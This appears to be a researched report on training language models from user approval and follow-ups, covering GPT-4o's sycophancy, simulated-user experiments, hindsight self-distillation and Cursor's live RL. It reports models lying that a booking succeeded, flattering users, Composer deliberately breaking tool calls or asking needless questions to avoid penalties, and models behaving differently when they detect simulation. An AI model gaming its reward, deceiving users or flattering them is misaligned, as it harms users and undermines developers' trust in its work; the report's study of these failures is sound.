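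A useful check on a reward needs to fail in different circumstances from the reward. OpenAI's expert testers provided such a check. They spend time with each model before launch and judge whether it behaves as the Model Spec intends. Some of them said that the new model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

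Both accounts agree that the company launched the model because the user metrics were good. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

### How far the cause is established

OpenAI said in its "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes the most direct test, which would be to retrain the same update without the thumbs reward.

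ChatGPT had also been sycophantic before this update. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG, but that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. The thumbs-up reward was introduced in April, so it can't explain GG's sycophancy.

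It isn't clear how new the use of thumbs data was. OpenAI's first statement about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of shaping its models, while the longer account calls the thumbs reward "additional". In a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison took this to be the first time OpenAI had used the data this way, which surprised him because the company had been collecting it for a couple of years.

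Research on other models also suggests that feedback alone does not explain sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. After learning to imitate example responses, the models already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as they would after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases came during a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, when the share of cases in which OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

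These models learned from prepared pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so the study doesn't test the effect of adding live user approval to an assistant's rewards. Its results do make it plausible that much of GPT-4o's sycophancy came from sources other than live user approval and that the April update amplified it.

OpenAI later produced stronger evidence about what caused a different habit, its models' increasing mentions of goblins and gremlins in metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how researchers compared responses to the same training task with and without these words to see which reward favoured them. A reward for a "Nerdy" personality tended to score the goblin responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. A similar comparison of flattering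 and candid responses under the thumbs reward would have strengthened OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o incident, but its accounts of the update don't report one.

### Experiments on training for approval

Williams and Carroll demonstrated the general danger in 2024, before the GPT-4o update. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training and used other models to play users who rated its responses. After each round, they trained the Llama model on the ratings and used the new version to generate the next round's conversations.

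In one scenario, a user asks for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, even though the original model had almost never behaved this way in most of the scenarios.

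The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the policy switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of making one, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding conventional safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data.

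Existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the harmful models, and the added safety data could even improve their scores. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI plans to add to its launch process could therefore miss a model that behaves badly only in particular situations, though they would probably have caught the April update, whose flattery was obvious to users within days.

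Williams and Carroll chose scenarios where they expected problems, and in most of them every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Their results therefore show that a model can find harmful ways to gain approval, but not how often it would do so with real users. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similarly large effect from training two Llama models for user satisfaction. After training, the models made a positive claim in 84.5% of cases where the truth was unknown, up from 20.9%, and in 67.9% of cases where the truth was negative, up from 11.8%.

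*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found smaller and less consistent effects. El and Zou had two small models, a Qwen model and a Llama model, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and the model learned to imitate the winner. Across five types of harmful content, the rate rose in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, and disinformation in its social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.0%. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell from 7.8% to 6.6%.

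The training method may explain part of the difference. El and Zou made one pass through a fixed set of winning texts, while Williams and Carroll repeated the cycle until the reward stopped rising. El and Zou also tested a variant of the trained Llama model on real people, who preferred its sales pitches to the original model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The simulated customers' preferences carried over to humans, at least in that task.

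### What OpenAI has said since

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems in a model as reasons to block its launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an opt-in trial before release. OpenAI had already promised in its first statement to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when collecting and using feedback.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't explain the change or say whether thumbs ratings still served as a reward. It also said the company looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because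 nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

For GPT-5, released that month, OpenAI scored responses to production-like conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

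These are large improvements, but they raise the same question as the thumbs ratings did in April. OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader that measured the improvement was independent of the one that provided the reward. If one grader did both, the model could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that grader detects. The A/B tests do show that the improvement extended to real conversations.

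OpenAI still uses users' preferences between responses to train the router that launched with GPT-5, which chooses the model that answers each request. The router's training signals also include users' decisions to switch models and measured correctness.

Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

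## Learning from what users write next

Users often explain in their next message what was wrong with a response, which a thumbs-down doesn't show. For example, someone who asked for a graph might then write "please label the y-axis." To train on these follow-up messages, a developer has to work out which ones comment on the previous response, what that response should have been, and whether the user is right.

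### What a follow-up can reveal

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The first recipe wasn't wrong, because the user added or changed a requirement after receiving it. A reply like "you left out the cooking time" would point to an error, and "I asked for metric units" would point to a missed instruction. A developer would want future recipes to include cooking times and use the requested units, but not to be vegan by default.

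Neither silence nor a change of subject shows whether the user was satisfied, and changes of subject are common. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Another 27% tried again with added detail or feedback, 5% repeated the request unchanged, and only 1.3% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were new attempts with feedback.

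### Finding feedback in two public logs

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and contains more test questions and ill-defined tasks than WildChat does.

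The researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand. They marked each user message after the first as praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the response was wrong, saying how to correct it, or asking for missing information. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, compared with 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message on, nearly all messages did. These shares are higher than those Jin and colleagues found, perhaps because the sample is small and distinguishing a correction from a new request takes judgement.

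To label more conversations, Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini with definitions and examples. It separated feedback from other messages with 81% accuracy on three-message excerpts but only 42% on whole conversations. In whole conversations, it found 36% of the feedback. When it also had to tell praise from complaints, only 30% of the messages it labelled as negative feedback had the same human label.

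Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints because praise was a risky signal. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and they saw users praising models for complying with inappropriate requests. Many of the praised LMSYS responses came from attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in each group, whether users had praised the response, complained about it or done neither, so refusals explain little of the negative feedback.

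### Why complaints helped on only one benchmark

The next experiment tested whether using the content of a complaint produces better training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote new responses to requests that had drawn complaints, either from scratch or after reading the original response and the complaint. As a control, it also answered randomly chosen requests from scratch. Two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, then learned to imitate 20,000 of these responses in each condition.

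MTBench has 80 two-part questions written by people, with an average length of 92 tokens (words or pieces of words). WildBench has 1,024 harder questions from real users, averaging 499 tokens, and the researchers used 500 of them. GPT-4 graded the responses, on a different scale for each benchmark:

| Training data | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
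| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, complaint ignored | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, complaint used | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, complaint ignored | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, complaint used | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint increased the MTBench score in three of four comparisons and made almost no difference in the fourth. It lowered the WildBench score every time, by as much as 20 points, and Vicuna scored worse there than before training. Mistral's large gains over its starting point came mostly from imitating a stronger model, since random requests produced them too.

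Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows such instructions less closely. The training data would encourage this, because each example pairs the original request with a response to the later, fuller one. For example, "give me a pasta recipe" could be paired with a vegan recipe because the user asked for one later.

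Many complaints have this problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it judged that the feedback should in 47.9% of cases. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split follow-ups from real conversations into separate points. Only 19% of the points were requirements for any valid answer, while 43% were optional refinements and 38% gave no usable direction for improvement. The poor detector probably added to the noise in Liu and colleagues' data.

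### Whether the judges miss the improvement

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation instead. They asked models to revise faulty responses with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. But when a stronger model judged the two revisions side by side, it more often preferred the one written without feedback. Even when only the revision with feedback had solved the problem, the judge chose it in 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. It seemed to favour better style over corrected content.

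Another model judged whether each problem was solved. On the real conversations, its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence is stronger for faults the researchers inserted themselves, where kappa was 0.81. For those faults, feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 86% to 96% and Qwen's from 43% to 78%.

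Liu and colleagues' own data also contain signs of judge bias. On LMSYS, a reward model preferred the response that used the complaint to the one written from scratch in 48% of cases when it could see the complaint, and in 19% when it couldn't. Judge bias explains the WildBench losses less well, because those scores came from new questions that no user had complained about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models on the revisions. Both results can be true if a complaint helps a model repair the original response but helps little with answering other users.

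### Rescoring a response in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the complaint without writing a new response. Their method, *self-distillation*, trains a model to behave as it would have behaved if it had seen the user's reply in advance:

1. The model reads a conversation *x* and writes a response *y*.
2. The user replies with a message *o*.
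3. The training program adds *o* to the original prompt, with a note that this is a future user message that should guide the answer.
4. The same model reads the extended prompt and calculates how likely it would now be to produce each token of *y*.
5. The program compares this probability with the original one. For token *i*, the difference is A<sub>i</sub> = log π(y<sub>i</sub> | x, o) − log π(y<sub>i</sub> | x), where π is the model's probability for that token given the earlier tokens of the response.
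6. Training makes tokens with a positive A<sub>i</sub> more likely in response to *x* alone, and those with a negative A<sub>i</sub> less likely.

In the paper's example, the user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user then complains, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the calculation for the first three tokens might look like this:

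| Token | Probability before the complaint | Probability after it | A<sub>i</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.06 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, where the response should have ended. The probability of "YES" hardly changes, whereas a single low reward for the whole response would have lowered it too. The penalty for "water" is smaller because the model has to continue after the comma.

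An unrelated reply should produce almost no signal. When a user asked for an email and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the differences were close to zero throughout. They were occasionally slightly positive after a change of topic, so moving on sometimes counts as mild approval.

### Results of self-distillation

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat chosen because the users' replies contain feedback. For Qwen3-8B, they also tried 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations:

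| Benchmark | Before | WildFeedback | Random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and code. Two versions of Olmo3-7B improved by about one point on AlpacaEval. The paper gives no error ranges for these benchmarks, so the smallest changes may be noise. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged responses, which older GPT models had written, lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those responses.

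The method also quickly adapted responses to individual tastes. In one test, another model simulated a user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, Qwen3-4B's responses beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, Qwen3-4B soon adapted to the new ones.

Self-distillation from whole follow-ups still mixes necessary corrections with personal wishes. Li and colleagues therefore use self-distillation only for points that any valid answer would need, and train a second component to decide whether an optional refinement would suit the new request. On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated user feedback, their method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49.2 to 55.9, compared with 49.6 for self-distillation from whole follow-ups. For a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, their method raised the score from 49.8 to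 53.2, while self-distillation from whole follow-ups lowered it to 48.7.

Real feedback is less helpful than this benchmark suggests. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97% of the simulated tasks but in about half of the real ones. After training on real conversations, Ministral improved by only about one percentage point on new requests from real users.

### Learning whose wish it was

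Jin and colleagues keep track of who made each complaint, so that one user's wish for vegan recipes need not change the recipes everyone else gets. A model summarises each user's past conversations in a short description, which they call a persona. When a user's follow-up shows dissatisfaction, the model being trained rewrites its response to address it. *Direct preference optimisation*, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, then trains the model to favour the rewrite over the original, given the conversation and the persona.

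For each request without a useful follow-up, the model generates 64 responses. A reward model given the persona picks the best and the worst, which become the training pair.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with messages from WildChat users and tested it on later conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model imitated each user and compared the new responses with ChatGPT's originals. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on responses rewritten using the users' follow-up messages. Training on responses rewritten without those messages raised the win rate to 46.3%, so the follow-ups account for only about 6 of the 20 points gained. On AlpacaEval, which gives the model no information about the user, using the follow-ups made almost no difference (35.2% versus 34.7%).

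The reward-model version won 51.3% of the comparisons with ChatGPT. In a study, ten participants preferred both trained versions to the original Llama nearly three times out of four.

The results depended heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded a rewrite if a reward model scored it below the original, and also removed low-quality examples. Training on follow-ups raised the score on the user-based test by 23.4 points with these filters, but by only 2.5 without them. The method therefore relied on an ordinary reward model to select which user comments to use.

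### Estimating what silence means

These methods learn little or nothing from users who are silent. The correction for missing reactions that Wang and colleagues propose does use silence, although it works with actions such as copying a response and not with text. If *p* is the estimated probability that the user likes a response, and *t* the probability that they copy it if they do, the probability that they liked a response they didn't copy is

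P(liked | not copied) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose users like 80% of both factual answers and casual replies, but copy 90% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the casual replies they like. If a response isn't copied, the chance that the user liked it is 29% for a factual answer and 79% for a casual reply. The reward model trains on these probabilities, whereas the usual approach would count both as failures.

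Wang and colleagues tested their corrected reward model on three rating datasets. It explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% for a reward model that treated silence as dislike. A policy trained with the corrected model also scored higher on three safety benchmarks.

A real log would be a harder test because it shows only how often users copy a response, which is the product *pt*. If 80% of users like a response and 5% of those users copy it, the copy rate is 4%, the same as if 5% like it and 80% of those copy it. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. The method also corrects for the kind of response but not the kind of user, so users who react unusually often would still have more influence.

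### When the user is wrong

In several of these experiments, the complaints were correct by design. Jin and colleagues also simulated users who objected only to steps in mathematical solutions that human annotators had marked as wrong. Training on these objections raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Real users' complaints can be wrong, and they may become less reliable as models improve.

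Suppose 2% of users who get a correct answer object to it, as do half of those who get an incorrect one. If the model is right 80% of the time, about 14% of the complaints are mistaken. If it is right 98% of the time, about 66% are mistaken. Users object at the same rates in both cases, but the more accurate model makes fewer real errors for them to complain about.

Self-distillation can reinforce a user's mistake because it relies on how the user's complaint changes the model's own probabilities. Suppose the model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital and the user insists that it is Sydney. If the probability of "Canberra" falls from 95% to 38% after the model reads the complaint, A<sub>i</sub> is −0.92, and training makes the right answer less likely.

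*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models readily defer to a user's objection even when it is flawed, and do so more often when the objection includes reasoning. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the persuasive effect of the user's disagreement from that of the wrong answer the user proposes. For short factual questions, almost all of the effect came from the proposed answer.

A user may also want something the model shouldn't provide. If someone responds to a refusal with "stop lecturing me and give me the instructions", the words of the refusal become less likely in hindsight. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell benign feedback from adversarial feedback. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt, but they don't test this. Their theoretical argument doesn't remove the problem, because it shows that, under idealised assumptions,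 self-distillation maximises the user's hidden reward, which for a malicious user includes getting the instructions.

A user's thanks can be as misleading as a complaint. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a very small model shop for simulated users by day and train each night on the attempts the users seemed to approve of, based on a separate model's reading of their reactions. An early version of this second model classified polite farewells, such as thanking the assistant for trying, as approval. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, each having learned from one to three such messages.

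A later version first checked whether the user's message gave a clear verdict. For two weeks, the results of four of five runs stayed close to those of training on true outcomes, but they were much worse by day 60 because the clear verdicts had provided too little to learn from. In a customer-service test, the reader interpreted the messages correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it approved had failed. The simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had made the requested change, so they thanked it even when it hadn't.

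Results from Don-Yehiya and colleagues imply that a model used to filter out mistaken feedback is more likely to reject a complaint when the complaint contains information the model lacks. The researchers compared faults that Gemini could repair on its own with faults it could repair only after feedback. When Gemini judged another model's revisions, it identified the correct one in 88% of cases for the first group and 72% for the second.

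Developers can check some complaints against outside evidence, for example by running code that a user says has crashed. They can also use complaints only in aggregate, as Cursor does when it compares versions of its coding model by their rates of dissatisfied follow-ups. If a steady share of complaints is mistaken, the errors would affect all versions alike.

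## How Cursor retrains coding models on what developers keep or reject

A coding tool can record whether the developer keeps what the model wrote. Cursor, an AI code editor, has used this as a reward to train two models: Tab, which completes code as the developer types, and Composer, a coding agent. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which acquired Cursor in August 2026, renamed the product Grok Build in November.

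### When Tab should show nothing

Each time a developer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts their next edit. If the editor shows the prediction, the developer can press the Tab key to accept it or ignore it. By September 2025, Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*), so these choices gave Cursor far more labels than a thumbs-up button could.

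Wrong suggestions distract developers, so when even a perfect model couldn't know what the developer will do next, it is best to suggest nothing. According to a 2022 analysis that Jain cites, GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, used a separate filter that calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to decide when to make a suggestion.

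Jain explains the idea with a simplified reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only if *p* is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. More generally, rewards of 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one put the threshold at *t*, so raising *t* would train the model to make fewer suggestions.

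With these rewards alone, Tab would do best by making trivial suggestions. A closing bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance would earn 0.70 on average, while a whole function with a 40% chance would earn only 0.15. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes this problem in Copilot, where a heavy focus on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub also began to optimise for the number of characters that users accepted and kept. Cursor's actual reward accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more, but Jain doesn't give the formula.

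The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would show 79 in the same situations and users would still accept about 25, but rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Users were interrupted less often, and they accepted about as much code unless the suggestions also changed in size.

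### Why the data has to be fresh

Tab learns by a *policy gradient* method, which estimates how a small change in the model's weights would change its average reward. The estimate uses this formula:

∇J = E[R(*s*, *a*) ∇log π(*a* | *s*)]

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model does, R is the reward, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model does *a* in that state. J is the average reward, and ∇ means the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Training with this formula makes actions with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely.

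E stands for an average over the current model's actions, so Cursor needs on-policy data, meaning data collected from the current model. Suppose an old version made a certain bad suggestion in half of the relevant situations and the current one makes it in 5%. A batch of 1,000 old examples would contain 500 penalties for that suggestion, while a fresh batch would contain about 50. Training on the old batch would therefore penalize the suggestion ten times too heavily. In 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next step.

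### A new Composer every five hours

Composer gets most of its training in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe an additional stage that uses live traffic. They argue that a user's computer is much easier to simulate than the user, and that models of users introduce errors. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and then behave differently than they do in production.

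One cycle works as follows:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model, and records how they respond.
2. It gathers billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version on test suites, including CursorBench, an internal benchmark built from real coding sessions, to look for significant regressions.
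5. If the results are good, it deploys the new version and starts again.

This takes about five hours, so all or nearly all the data comes from the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that even with this data, the objective is noisy and needs large batches. Data from older versions of the model would make training even harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

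Part of the noise probably comes from having only one attempt at each request. In simulated training, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. The average result shows how hard the task is, and each attempt can be compared with it. When a live user rejects an edit, there is no other attempt to show whether the request was hard or the model did badly. Bad attempts also waste a real person's time. Cassano says the model must already be good before this stage, because people won't use a bad model and so won't provide feedback.

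Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no baselines, sample sizes or error ranges. If these are relative changes and, for example, 60% of edits persisted before, 61.4% would persist after. These gains are modest, but they could add up in a process that repeats several times a day.

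Cursor's test, like OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update, probably measured much of what the reward had encouraged. Cursor doesn't publish its full reward, but part of it comes from the model's edits, and the rest presumably resembles the other signals in the test.

### Broken tool calls

An agent reads files and runs commands through *tool calls*, which have to follow a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. As a result, its coding model, Composer, learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

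Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. A task with a 20% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.6. An attempt discarded because of a broken call has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 here. A broken call therefore has a higher expected reward than a genuine attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

Jackson and colleagues don't explain how broken calls became more common even though they were never in the training data. The penalties on ordinary failures probably caused this indirectly. The probabilities of the model's possible actions add up to 100%, so if training makes ordinary attempts less likely, actions that aren't penalized become more likely. Suppose a model breaks 2% of its calls on hard tasks, and each round of training multiplies the weight of ordinary attempts by 0.8 but leaves the weight of broken calls unchanged. Broken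 calls would make up 16% of the total after ten rounds and 64% after twenty. The post describes Composer as breaking the calls deliberately, but broken calls could become more common in this way without any plan.

Comparing several attempts at the same task would reduce the problem but not remove it. On a hard task the average reward is low, so an ordinary failure isn't far below it. But once an attempt was visibly going wrong, continuing would still tend to earn a below-average reward, and a broken call would still avoid that.

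Missing outcomes like these are a form of *censored data*. Heart reactions were also often missing from Meta's data, but that was because users chose whether to react. Composer's own behaviour determined whether Cursor counted an outcome, so the model could learn in training to keep bad outcomes from being counted.

A similar gap can arise when developers exclude attempts that exceed a length limit. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites one study in which this exclusion made outputs lengthen too quickly and another that found mixed effects. One possible explanation for the lengthening is that failing attempts could avoid a penalty by running past the limit. Cursor saw no benefit from the exclusion in small experiments and kept the overlong attempts in Composer 2's training.

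Cursor fixed the problem with broken calls by including them as negative examples. The penalty for a broken call should be at least as large as the penalty for an ordinary failure. If it were only 0.5 in the example above, a broken call would still have a higher expected reward than a genuine attempt with less than a 25% chance of success. Jackson and colleagues don't give the size of the penalty or say how they discovered the problem.

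*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz, April 2026) describes alerts at Cursor that go off when tool errors rise well above the normal rate for a particular tool and model. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools and instructions. The system also sorts errors by cause, separating invalid arguments from outages at an outside provider. Cursor built it to find bugs in the harness, but it could also help with training. A training reward needs the same distinction, because penalising Composer for someone else's outage would add noise.

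### Questions instead of edits

Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues say that the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in the reward function, and that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened.

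Tab's reward also gives 0 for showing no suggestion, which works well because the developer just keeps typing. But someone who asks Composer to fix a crash and gets an unnecessary question still has the crash, so scoring that question 0 ignores the delay it caused.

A fixed threshold would not by itself explain a steep fall, because Composer would go on making any edit whose chance of success was above it. The post doesn't say what the quirk was. One reward that would behave this way compares each edit with the average edit and ignores responses without edits. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of request, on which users keep 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the edits. The average is 60%, so training discourages edits on the two riskier kinds and questions replace them. The average of the remaining edits is now 80%, which puts the 70% kind below it, and the process repeats:

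| Stage | Requests that get an edit | Share of edits kept | Kept edits per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 60% | 60 |
| Questions replace edits on the two riskiest kinds | 50% | 80% | 40 |
| Questions replace edits on the next kind | 25% | 90% | 22.5 |

The share of edits that users keep rises at every stage, while the amount of useful work falls by more than half. Someone who measured only the share of edits kept would conclude that the model was improving.

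Cursor noticed the change by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and then modified the reward to stabilise the rate. It hasn't published the modification. An obvious option is to penalise questions. If a kept edit earns +1, an undone edit −1 and a question −0.4, asking has a higher expected reward than editing only when the edit has less than a 30% chance of being kept. But a fixed penalty also discourages questions that the user would welcome. To penalise only needless questions, the grader would have to judge whether the request was ambiguous, which is often unclear.

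Meta's signals had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions, but neither company's reward measured whether a question was worth asking.

Cursor has separate tests for whether a model acts, asks or pushes back when it should. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists one that uses ambiguous prompts and another that checks whether the model leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor describes tests of when an agent should push back or ask for clarification, and when it should trust a user who has explicitly confirmed a decision. He says users want different balances between the two, so even a good test can't identify a single correct rate of asking.

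### What a kept edit means

Heule and Katz define Cursor's *Keep Rate* as the fraction of an agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. A low rate suggests users had to repair the code by hand or ask the agent to try again. Keep Rate is a better signal than the click that accepts an edit, because it also reflects edits that users accept and later undo.

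The table above shows why the Keep Rate should be read alongside the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues don't report the editing rate in their A/B test, so some of the 2.28% gain in persistence could come from the model attempting fewer risky edits. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because dissatisfied follow-ups also fell, and users who got questions instead of working code would probably have complained more.

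Users may also keep code for reasons that have little to do with its quality. They may not have run it yet, or they may decide that code that works but is badly organised isn't worth ten minutes of tidying. If enough users leave such code alone, training will favour code that is just good enough to keep. Developers may also delete good code, for example when they abandon the feature it belonged to.

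Cursor supplements the Keep Rate with a language model that reads the user's replies. Heule and Katz treat moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success and pasting a stack trace as a reliable sign of failure. Moving on is probably better evidence of success here than a change of subject is in a chatbot, since the next feature often depends on the last one working. But a developer may also move on after giving up and writing the code by hand. The Keep Rate would reflect that failure if the agent's code was gone by the time Cursor checked.

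### Can users stop reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step between the user's action and the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that hacks are harder to sustain than in a simulation. A model that cheats on a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it by definition produces a better model.

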